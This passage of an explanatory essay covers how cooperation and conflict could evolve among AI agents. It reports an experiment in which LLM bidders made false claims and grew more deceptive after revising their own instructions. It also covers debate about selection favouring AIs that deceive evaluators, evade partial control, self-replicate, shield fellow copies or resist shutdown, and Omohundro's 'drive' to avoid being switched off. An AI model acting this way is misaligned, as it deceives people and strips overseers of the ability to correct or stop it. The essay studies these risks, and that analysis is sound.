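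Proof-of-work usually fails the separating condition when it is used as a sign of good intentions. A cooperator and a defector with the same hardware spend the same amount on the same calculation, as in the example where both types spend 4. The proof shows that its sender has resources, and a successful thief may have more of them than anyone else. Making agents spend resources to communicate, as the Survival Arena simulation does, would also reveal nothing about intentions if honest and dishonest messages used the same amount. The exchange of business cards described in the previous section doesn't show what either player intends either, though in Omohundro's summary the signalling uses up the players' processing.

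Burning compute can still help cooperators when defectors gain less from each partner than cooperators do. In the discussion of Smirnov's survival-cost model, a defector who finds a new victim every round earns 50 over ten rounds, while a cooperator who keeps one partner earns 30. If each new partnership requires a calculation that lowers an agent's payoff by f, the defector loses 10f and the cooperator loses f. The cooperator then earns more if 30 − f > 50 − 10f, which means f must be above about 2.2. When f is 3, the cooperator earns 27 and the defector 20. The calculation would not stop a defector who stays with one partner and cheats only in the last round, since that defector also loses f only once.

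Scarcity changes the cost of such signals too. Suppose being believed is worth 10, and that when compute is plentiful a signal costs honest agents 2 and cheats 6. Both send it, so receivers can't tell them apart. If compute becomes twice as valuable, the costs rise to 4 and 12, and only honest agents send the signal. If it becomes six times as valuable, the costs are 12 and 36, and nobody does. Moderate scarcity could make a signal informative, while severe scarcity would eliminate it unless the benefit of finding a good partner also rose. Cheaper hardware would lower the costs, so receivers would have to keep making the problem harder to keep the signal informative.

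An agent could also show its capacity by using the same compute to do useful work for others. In Gintis and colleagues' model, this would be just as informative as wasting the compute, and the group would benefit.

### Deposits that only cheats lose

A forfeitable deposit comes much closer to revealing intentions, because an agent loses it only if it cheats. If an agent gains 3 by cheating a partner, a deposit of more than 3 means that anyone who accepts the deal and cheats will lose overall.

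*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studs how such commitments evolve in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. A proposer pays ε to set up an agreement, cooperates if the other player accepts, and refuses to play otherwise. Anyone who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer δ. The table shows the payoffs for b = 3, c = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 2.

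| Proposer's partner | Proposer gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Defector who refuses agreements | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer, who accepts and then defects | 0 | 1 |
| Free-rider, who cooperates only under an agreement someone else pays for | 1 | 2 |

Two proposers each pay the set-up cost half the time. Free-riders do better than proposers when the two meet, but they defect against each other and earn nothing. Han and colleagues derive the conditions under which a lone proposer is more likely to take over a population of defectors, fake committers or free-riders than a lone member of that population is to take over the proposers:

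ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4.

In the example, the set-up cost must be below 1.33 to protect proposers from free-riders, and the compensation must be above 1.75 to protect them from fake committers. When the compensation δ is 2, a fake committer gains 1 from each proposer it cheats. But proposers can still spread, because they earn 1.5 from one another while fake committers earn nothing from one another. Commitments can therefore sustain cooperation with smaller deposits than a fully separating signal would need.

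In Han and colleagues' calculations for a population of 100, proposers were in the majority most of the time when the cost of setting up agreements was low. Once δ was large enough, raising it further made little difference. The set-up cost mattered more, and when it exceeded its limit, free-riders took over, followed by defectors. Unconditional cooperators could also replace proposers because they avoid the set-up cost. Defectors could then invade, much as they do when unconditional cooperators replace grim-trigger players, but proposers later recovered.

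If proposers insist on splitting the set-up cost, the conditions loosen to ε < 2(b − c) and δ > c + ε/4, so in the example ε must be below 4 and δ above 1.25. Han and colleagues also compared commitments with punishment that nobody agrees to in advance. When punishing cost the punisher about 0.05, the punishment had to reach about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements with a low set-up cost. Punishment worked better when the set-up cost was high, since it also reached the free-riders, but unlike commitments, it can be used against cooperators.

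According to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, proposers in a one-shot game need agents that accept agreements without proposing them as allies against defectors, unless they can tell beforehand who will accept. In repeated games, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found that agreements can survive frequent mistakes if an agent that breaks one can make a sufficiently costly apology. An apology is also a signal, and cheats can keep apologising if it costs too little.

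The mechanism depends on enforcement. If cheats pay compensation only half the time, the average payment is δ/2, so the minimum δ in the first example rises from 1.75 to 3.5. Someone also has to decide whether an agent defected, which may be easy when it promised a payment or a file that passes a test, and hard when it promised good advice. Deposits also tie up resources. An honest agent with a balance of 2 cannot post a deposit of 3, so scarcity could exclude poor cooperators but not rich defectors.

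### Bids with nothing at stake

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested AI agents in a market where lying carried no penalty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits, and the client sees only what the bidders claim. An auditor compares the claims with the profiles but doesn't influence the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both client and auditor, and it chose the same winner as human experts in 96 percent of 50 sampled sessions.

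After a five-round session, an agent reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions once. The table gives the results when those instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception. Each cell shows the figure before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
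| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Agents made false claims about their abilities in at least 84 percent of sessions even before the rewrite, so the rewrite mainly made such claims more frequent. In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues told some agents to favour honesty when they revised their instructions. Gemini then won every contract, but it still made false claims in about 40 percent of its turns. Advice to deceive carried over better to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every time after that advice, while Qwen won about two thirds of the time after advice to be honest.

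The size of the improvement is uncertain. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that test, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 12 percent for any model, although the client was told to name one of them the winner. With one turn per session, the last two columns should also be equal by definition, but they are far apart. Some of the change may therefore come from differences in procedure or scoring.

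Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test whether a population of deceivers could resist invasion by honest agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that each agent changed individually and no selection acted on a population. The result is evidence about what agents learn when false claims win contracts.

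The separating condition also predicts this, since a false bid cost no more than a true one. Even when the bidders could question each other, at least 80 percent of sessions contained a false claim before any rewriting. Neither bidder could see the other's profile. Ying and colleagues did not try making lies expensive, though their auditor could have decided who forfeits a deposit. If a contract were worth 10, the auditor caught half of all false bids, and a cheat kept the contract even when caught, the deposit would have to exceed 20 to make lying unprofitable.

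## Whether competition for resources would breed selfish AI systems

Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment did not involve selection, but a real market might. Companies copy and extend the AI systems that bring in money and users and drop the others, so a trait that helps a system do well could spread even if nobody wanted it. Researchers have debated since 2023 whether such selection would favour selfish systems, and the debate reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026.

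### The argument from selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), makes the fullest case that competition for resources would breed selfish AI systems. It argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that such selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

"Selfish" here describes a system's behavior, whatever its motives. A selfish system spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, as a cuckoo does by laying its eggs in another bird's nest. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build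 more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. A system could therefore count as selfish while doing exactly what its owner asked. This broad definition makes it easier to conclude that competition would breed selfish AI systems, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming than the word "selfish" suggests.

Hendrycks argues that selection will act on AI systems because they meet three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Firms already tailor AI systems to different jobs, and users adopt some more than others. Even when developers train a new model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before, so the new model resembles earlier ones without being an exact copy.

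The Price equation makes these conditions precise. Let z be 1 for an agent with a certain trait and 0 for an agent without it, so the average, z̄, is the trait's share of the population. Let f be the number of copies an agent leaves, and f̄ the average number. From one generation to the next,

change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z).

The first term, a covariance, is positive when agents with the trait leave more copies than average. The second term covers changes made during copying, where z′ is the average trait among an agent's copies and E is an average that gives more weight to agents with more copies.

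In one of Hendrycks's examples, some firms tell their agents never to break the law, while less careful firms tell theirs not to get caught. The less constrained agents have more options, so they will sometimes do better. If they leave 11 copies for every 10 that the law-abiding agents leave, and each kind starts as half the population, the less constrained agents will make up 52.4 percent of it after one generation and about 91 percent after 24. Hendrycks expects software to go through many generations in the span of one human generation.

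That calculation leaves out the second term. If developers find and correct one in ten of the less constrained copies each generation, only 9.9 remain for every 10 of the others, and the trait declines from any starting share. If they correct only one in twenty, its share settles at 45 percent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so those conditions alone don't determine whether selfish systems take over.

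Hendrycks expects several harmful traits to give AIs an advantage. An AI that merely appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An AI that is deeply embedded in a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than a simpler rival because it is harder to switch off. Hendrycks also notes that developers gave up transparent programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for more powerful neural networks that they understand less well. This is good evidence that competition can favour performance over safety, but weaker evidence that it favours selfishness, because the networks won by doing better at what people wanted.

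### Why the usual routes to cooperation might leave humans out

Selection can also produce cooperation, through mechanisms such as those on Nowak's list. Hendrycks goes through most of them and argues that they would do little for humans.

Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer. Under Nowak's condition for repeated encounters, the probability of another round must exceed c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the value of the help received in return. If human help becomes worth less to AI systems than the cost of helping humans, c/b exceeds 1 and no probability is high enough. Hendrycks compares this with the way people treat ravens, with which they rarely cooperate. Reputation fails for the same reason, because AI systems benefit from a good reputation among humans only if humans can reward it. Humans can do so at present, since they own the servers and pay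 the bills. The argument applies to a future in which AI systems could get computing power without human consent.

Kin selection would make matters worse. Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, but the conclusion still holds under the correct rule. If relatedness between humans and AIs is close to zero, selection favours almost no costly help between them, while AIs that share code would favour their own kind. Group selection has a similar effect, because groups of AIs without humans will outcompete mixed groups unless the humans add something. Hendrycks also notes that chimpanzees help members of their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

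Hendrycks also does not trust more intelligent systems to become more moral. For that to protect humans, moral truths would have to exist, be discoverable by reasoning, and be good for humans, and AIs would have to act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with more AIs.

These arguments suggest that evolution left to itself is unlikely to produce AIs that help humans, but they do not show what happens when humans decide which AIs to copy. Hendrycks puts more hope in deliberate measures, such as better training incentives, an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters.

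### Selection as domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think the argument shifts between two meanings of natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), they accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding satisfies them too. The expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. His "Darwinian spaces" place populations on several scales, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. A typical animal population is a clear case of Darwinian evolution. AI development is a marginal one, because engineers make large planned changes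 and developers borrow ideas across lineages. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight do the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and they often kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. Competition among these dogs for the chance to reproduce is severe, yet it favours docility. Boudry and Friederich do not equate domesticated with safe, since breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

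But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and an AI might mislead its evaluators. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Kenneth Harris, 2026) models this problem. Each program designs its successors, and humans decide how much computing power those successors get. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, because a population that redesigns itself will almost never return to an earlier program.

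Fitness need not rise in this model, because a successful program may design poor successors. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one whose descendants remain like it. If humans reward genuine ability plus the extra credit a program gains by deceiving them, selection then favours both. For example, a program with 8 points of ability and 3 of deception scores 11, while an honest program with 10 points of ability scores 10. If programs receive resources according to their scores, the deceptive program spreads as fast as the less constrained agents in the earlier example.

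Boudry and Friederich anticipate a version of this objection, in which an AI understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfish aims. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Harris's result avoids this circularity because the programs in the model don't need aims, and some only have to score higher than they deserve. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that deceptiveness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This second reply is stronger, but it depends on how much deception developers can detect. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs and any changes to their designs in response to what humans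 or other AIs do.

Boudry and Friederich's disagreement with Hendrycks depends on the conditions under which AI systems evolve. Like him, they would expect AI systems to become selfish and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, a scenario they call "going feral". They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of evolving through blind selection, which would make the process less Darwinian but not necessarily better for humans.

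### When nobody does the breeding

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw almost the same line but think the world is closer to crossing it. Their paper, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026), defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection favors whichever systems spread best.

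In Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter and faster programs took over first. Parasites that relied on other programs to reproduce evolved next, followed by parasites of the parasites and programs with immunity. Programs also evolved to cooperate. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a Brighter Side of News summary of the PNAS paper, adds that cheats then invaded the cooperators. Ray had programmed none of these strategies, and the programs had almost no intelligence. Müller and colleagues conclude that AI could become dangerous well before it matches human abilities, much as the rabies virus manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

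They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things do. Animals mostly pass on random mutations, not what they learn during their lives. An AI system could write learned improvements into the version that others copy, merge with another model, or take useful code from a public library, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from their neighbours. Boudry and Friederich cite some of the same features, such as directed changes and borrowing between lineages, as reasons to regard AI evolution as less Darwinian. AI evolution can be both faster and less Darwinian. Directed changes speed it up, but they don't determine whether the selection that follows serves human aims.

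*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that AI systems and humans depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert what humans need to survive, even if it attacks no one. A program that copied itself until it used up the available electricity would be a cooperator by Requejo and Camacho's definition, provided it stole from nobody. Scarcity protects such agents from thieves in their models, but it does not protect one group from another that reaches a shared supply first.

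Müller and colleagues want humans to keep central control over AI reproduction. A person would have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would record where modifications and merged models came from, treating them as genetic material. They would also test routinely for deception so that it stopped being an advantage. The proposals also include licensing, staged releases, audits and ways to override a system.

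According to the HUN-REN account, this control must be "absolute and complete", because partial control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand is evasive, and each round of clean-up removes half of the evasive copies and 99 percent of the others. Each round multiplies the ratio of evasive copies to others by 50, so after two rounds evasive copies make up 71 percent of the survivors. If the survivors can multiply again, the next round will remove a much smaller share of them.

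### Whether a market is a breeder

Hendrycks thinks competition takes away humans' control over which AI systems are selected. A firm that insists on oversight loses to one that skips it to save time and money, so the cautious firm's preferences no longer affect which systems spread. Even if some developers build unselfish systems, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive safely, so competition, together with regulation and better engineering, has made flying much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder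 to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand its inner workings less well. But they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

The aviation example depends on customers bearing the risk, since a passenger who chooses a careless airline may die in a crash. A company that hires a careless AI agent has less reason to pay for a safer one if other people would suffer most of the damage. Liability laws could change this, and Boudry and Friederich include them among the pressures that can make competition safe.

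Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, raise a different objection. There is no single breeder, because anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. A firm may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at breaking into systems. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that varied aims make AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type. An addictive AI would be harmful in the way a cigarette is, because a company designed it that way.

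This is partly a dispute about words, since an AI that people bred to evade filters evades them just as well as one that evolved to. The point about variety is more substantive. It holds for traits that only some breeders want, but being hard to replace could help a system stay in use whatever its owner wants it for. Selection by many different users would then favor that trait.

A self-funding agent like the one in *Self-Sovereign Agent* doesn't fit neatly into either side's categories. Its income depends on its customers' preferences, as a product's does. But no human approves each copy, so it would fail Boudry and Friederich's own test for domestication, which is human control of reproduction. Customers might still reward honest work, but none of them would be responsible for stopping a dishonest agent and its copies.

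### How easily systems could escape control

Both sides agree that people still control how today's AI systems reproduce, but they disagree about how long that will last. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which had no bearing on whether humans could control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry answers that chess programs are now vastly better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. In his view, a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is poor evidence about agents that can write code and spend money.

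They also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. In this system, coding agents rewrite their own code, and an archive keeps promising versions as parents for the next ones. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that success on two sets of programming problems chosen by humans largely determines which agents reproduce, and compares the system to corn breeding.

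In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. It accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the claim that such evolution was close "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should act before the evidence is certain.

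They argue more specifically that people can judge complex systems only by watching what the systems do, and so may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but a company may run the same flawed model in millions of places, so its failures could do harm far more widely than one dangerous dog.

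The two sides also disagree about whether current AI systems deceive at all. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories and arguments in the way their training text suggests. He also says a deployed model has nothing to gain from lying, since its future copies don't depend on whether a lie succeeds. This may hold for a single conversation, but it is less convincing for a line of models, because developers decide what to build next partly by how well earlier models performed. Boudry says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which makes deception a disadvantage, but this applies only to deception the companies notice.

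According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that self-improving systems remained in closed test environments. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and in which they broke into other machines to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. The ability removes one obstacle to an ecosystem, but the copies would still have to pay for or steal computing power, vary, and survive for many generations.

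Boudry thinks that someone will probably release self-replicating AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that eliminating it would be very hard. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. This comparison offers limited reassurance because Boudry and Friederich, in their joint paper, class most computer viruses as replicators without mutation, so the record mostly shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers. Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction.

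Everyone in the exchange supports restrictions on releasing self-replicating agents, and Boudry would ban it. The practical difficulty is deciding when a system has become evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one version to the next
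- whether it can modify them
- whether rewards or market success favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to tools such as browsers and cloud servers

They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud resources or deploying themselves unsupervised, and would require developers to record each system's ancestry. Those records could also help settle the dispute by showing whether less controllable versions were leaving more descendants. Hendrycks relies mainly on general theory and the history of AI, Müller and colleagues on biology and digital organisms, and Boudry and Friederich on domestication and older technologies. None of them has measured selfishness rising in a commercial AI population, though researchers have begun to run simulated markets that select among agents' prompts.

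### Selfish towards whom?

People in this debate tend to conflate the claim that AI systems would exploit humans with the claim that they would fail to cooperate with one another, but either could be true without the other.

| | AI systems cooperate with one another | AI systems exploit one another |
|---|---|---|
| They serve humans | Agents divide up a job for their users | Agents working for rival firms sabotage each other |
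| They exploit humans | Agents help each other avoid being switched off | Agents take computing power from humans and from each other |

Hendrycks's discussion of reciprocity, kinship and groups belongs at the lower left of the table, because the same mechanisms that would leave humans out could lead AIs to help one another, which would make them more dangerous. Hendrycks also warns that evolution could lock AIs in perpetual conflict, which belongs at the lower right. The two predictions are compatible if AIs cooperate within groups and fight between them, as chimpanzees do, but they call for different responses. If AI systems are divided, humans might find allies among them. Boudry's plan to use obedient AIs against feral ones assumes that the two kinds will not join forces.

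The evolutionary models in the earlier sections address only the difference between the columns. When scarcity, memory limits or costly signals sustain cooperation in those models, agents cooperate with other members of their own population, and no one outside it influences the outcome. Tierra has no humans in it either. Selection for computing resources there produced parasites that exploited other programs, but it also produced cooperators, so exploitation need not be the only result.

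Kinship matters most in systems made up of many copies of one model. People who control the copying can favour copies that report each other's misconduct. But if the copies reproduce on their own, selection favours those that protect one another, as Hamilton's rule predicts. A company that used copies of one model to police each other would then be relying on the agents most strongly selected to cover for one another.

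## Whether self-improving agents would choose to cooperate or to fight

In most evolutionary models, agents inherit a strategy and follow it without reasoning about it. A self-improving agent, one that can change its own code, training or resources to become more capable, could work out beforehand whether a fight was worth having. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company worked on such systems, argued between 2007 and 2009 that these agents would compete for resources but would have good reason to make peace. A standard model of why countries go to war shows how that peace could fail even if both sides understood each other perfectly.

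### Why the same agent would want resources and peace

*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) starts from the fact that any activity takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). More of these would help with almost any goal, such as winning at chess or making money. Omohundro derives four "drives" from this: to use resources efficiently, to avoid being switched off, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of reaching the goal. An agent will have these drives unless its designers counteract them by choosing its goals carefully.

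Self-improvement should also make agents more consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever. Evolution removes such flaws only where something exposes them. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, presumably because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving agent could look for its own flaws before anything exploited them.

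For efficiency, Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gives an exact rule. Suppose an agent divides S units of memory between two programs and wants the lowest total running time. If one program gets s units, the best division satisfies

T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s),

where T₁ and T₂ are the two running times. In other words, one more unit of memory would speed up both programs equally. The same rule would apply to weapons. An agent should spend on them only until another unit would do as much good elsewhere, so a dangerous rival draws resources away from whatever the agent actually wants.

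Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, expects a lone agent to become compact and energy-efficient. Agents in conflict would instead make themselves complicated, so that rivals had to waste resources observing and modelling them. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thinks the waste would motivate both sides to make what his slides call a "Rational Peace".

However, agents that want peace may still fail to achieve it. Suppose two agents each have 100 units of resources and spend 30 on defences that cancel out. Both would be better off if they both disarmed, but if an agent that disarms alone loses everything, neither will disarm first. Omohundro therefore proposes social contracts that the agents enforce themselves, by monitoring one another, limiting how powerful any one of them can become, and punishing those who fail to punish.

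### Making conquest unprofitable

Omohundro also suggests a defence for weaker agents, which he calls "energy encryption". The weaker agent scrambles its stored energy so that only it can unscramble it, and destroys the key if a stronger agent takes over. Suppose the weaker agent has 100 units of energy, a takeover uses 10, and peaceful trade would bring the stronger agent 30. The stronger agent would gain 90 by conquest if the energy were unscrambled, but would lose 10 if it were scrambled, which makes trade the better choice.

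*Energy encryption*, a blog post about Omohundro's talk, says that the idea "seems impossible", and the talk doesn't explain how to do it. A software agent could do something similar by keeping its savings in a cryptocurrency wallet and deleting the key if attacked. This would not protect its servers or its future income.

The threat may also fail to deter an attack. Once a conqueror has won, the weaker agent gains nothing by destroying the key and might survive by handing it over. A stronger agent that expected this would attack anyway. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro discusses threats of this kind and describes a remedy that he credits to Carl Shulman. The agent changes its own goals so that it values retaliation, then shows its rival the change. But the rival would have to be sure that the goals it was shown were the agent's real ones.

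A related defence is for an agent to use few resources itself while forcing others to use many to sense, store and predict it. This relies on some problems being much easier to pose than to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product takes far longer by ordinary methods. The memory-exhausting exchanges in finite automaton games use a similar asymmetry. Omohundro's argument assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. That would guarantee only that some hard cases exist, and a defender would have to produce them reliably. The defence also wouldn't stop an attacker that can cut off the agent's power without predicting its behaviour.

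In his slides, Omohundro leaves open whether two entities of different power can coexist, and whether they would need built-in cooperation to do so. He is slightly more hopeful in the abstract of the same talk, where he writes that the asymmetry "appears to allow some range" of weaker entities to survive. That range probably has a limit, because as the gap in power widens, the stronger agent loses less in a takeover and gains less from trade. If the stronger agent wants the weaker one's chips, scrambled savings don't deter it.

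### When one side is about to grow stronger

Even two equal agents may fight if they will not stay equal. *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), starts from the puzzle that war destroys resources, so some peaceful division should always be better for both sides. Let the prize be worth 1, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon finds that rational opponents might still fight because they have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or because they cannot commit to a deal.

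Suppose two AI agents share a resource that yields 100 units in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner gets everything the resource yields from then on, and each agent loses 10 units. Each has an even chance of winning now, but after the first period one of them will improve itself and have a nine in ten chance.

If the agent that isn't improving fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140.

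If it waits, its rival could at best give it the whole of the first period. After that, the rival has to offer it only what it could expect from fighting at the new odds, so its total is at most

100 + (0.1 × 200 − 10) = 110.

The agent therefore attacks its rival. Each agent expects 140 from the fight, though both would have preferred a peaceful split that gave them 150 each. The rival would be willing to promise that split, but after improving it would have no reason to keep its promise.

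Neither agent in the example is mistaken about anything, and neither needs to want conquest for its own sake. Fearon stresses in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it fears a later attack.

Making the fight more destructive helps surprisingly little. If each side lost 20 instead of 10 by fighting, fighting now would be worth 130, but waiting would be worth only 100, because the agent's later threat to fight would be worthless. Each side would have to lose 50 before waiting was as good as fighting now. Slower improvement helps more. If the rival's chance of winning rose to 70 percent in the second period and 90 percent in the third, the other agent could get up to 150 by waiting, so it would have no reason to attack.

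Fearon's own model has no last period. Each period is worth 1, and a payoff one period later counts δ times as much. Side A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ after the first period. If B's later threat to fight still carries some weight, B attacks immediately when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B (1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, even odds at the start and a cost of half a period's output, B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise above about 56 percent, compared with 75 percent in the three-period example. The threshold is lower because, when the future is long, the most A can give up in one period is small relative to what B stands to lose. Agents that plan far ahead are therefore more sensitive to a sudden shift in power, although a long future usually helps cooperation in repeated games.

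A large advantage from striking first can cause the same trouble without any growth. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat is no help, since the victim isn't around to retaliate. If A wins with probability p_f when it attacks first and p_s when B does, no peace can enforce itself when

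p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

If whoever attacks first wins nine times in ten, a side's chance of winning is 90 percent when it attacks first and 10 percent when it is attacked. The two sides' combined losses from fighting would then have to be at least 80 percent of the prize's value for peace to hold. Backups that cut the attacker's chance to 54 percent would lower that figure to 8 percent. In this respect, an agent with copies in many places is therefore safer for others to live alongside. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace, and thinks they more often raise the chance of wars that have other causes.

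The remaining commitment problem arises when the prize is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it did not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Computing power is this kind of prize, since an agent could use whatever it won to win more. Fearon notes, however, that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change the odds of winning. Agents can trade computing time in very small amounts, which should make the problem easier to manage than it is with territory. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies all of these commitment problems.

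### What would make a promise credible

In the three-period example, if the improving agent gives up the whole first period, it must guarantee the other agent at least 40 of the remaining 200, and would not agree to more than 60. If it promised 40, it could later cut the amount to 10 and gain 30. A deposit of more than 30, which it would lose by breaking the promise, would remove the temptation, as long as whoever held the deposit could keep it from an agent that had just become much stronger.

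The improving agent could also limit its own improvement. If it stopped at a 75 percent chance of winning, waiting would be worth 140 to the other agent, the same as fighting. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A self-improving agent might share its improvements for the same reason, if it could show that it had shared all of them.

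Software agents may be able to commit themselves in ways that people can't. Omohundro suggests that agents could show each other their source code, or build a separate escrow agent that both could inspect. This would work well for a short program with rules anyone can read, but less well for a neural network, whose behavior is hard to predict from its parameters. An agent's ability to rewrite its own code, which causes the shift in power, also makes its promises harder to trust, because it can rewrite any promise written in that code.

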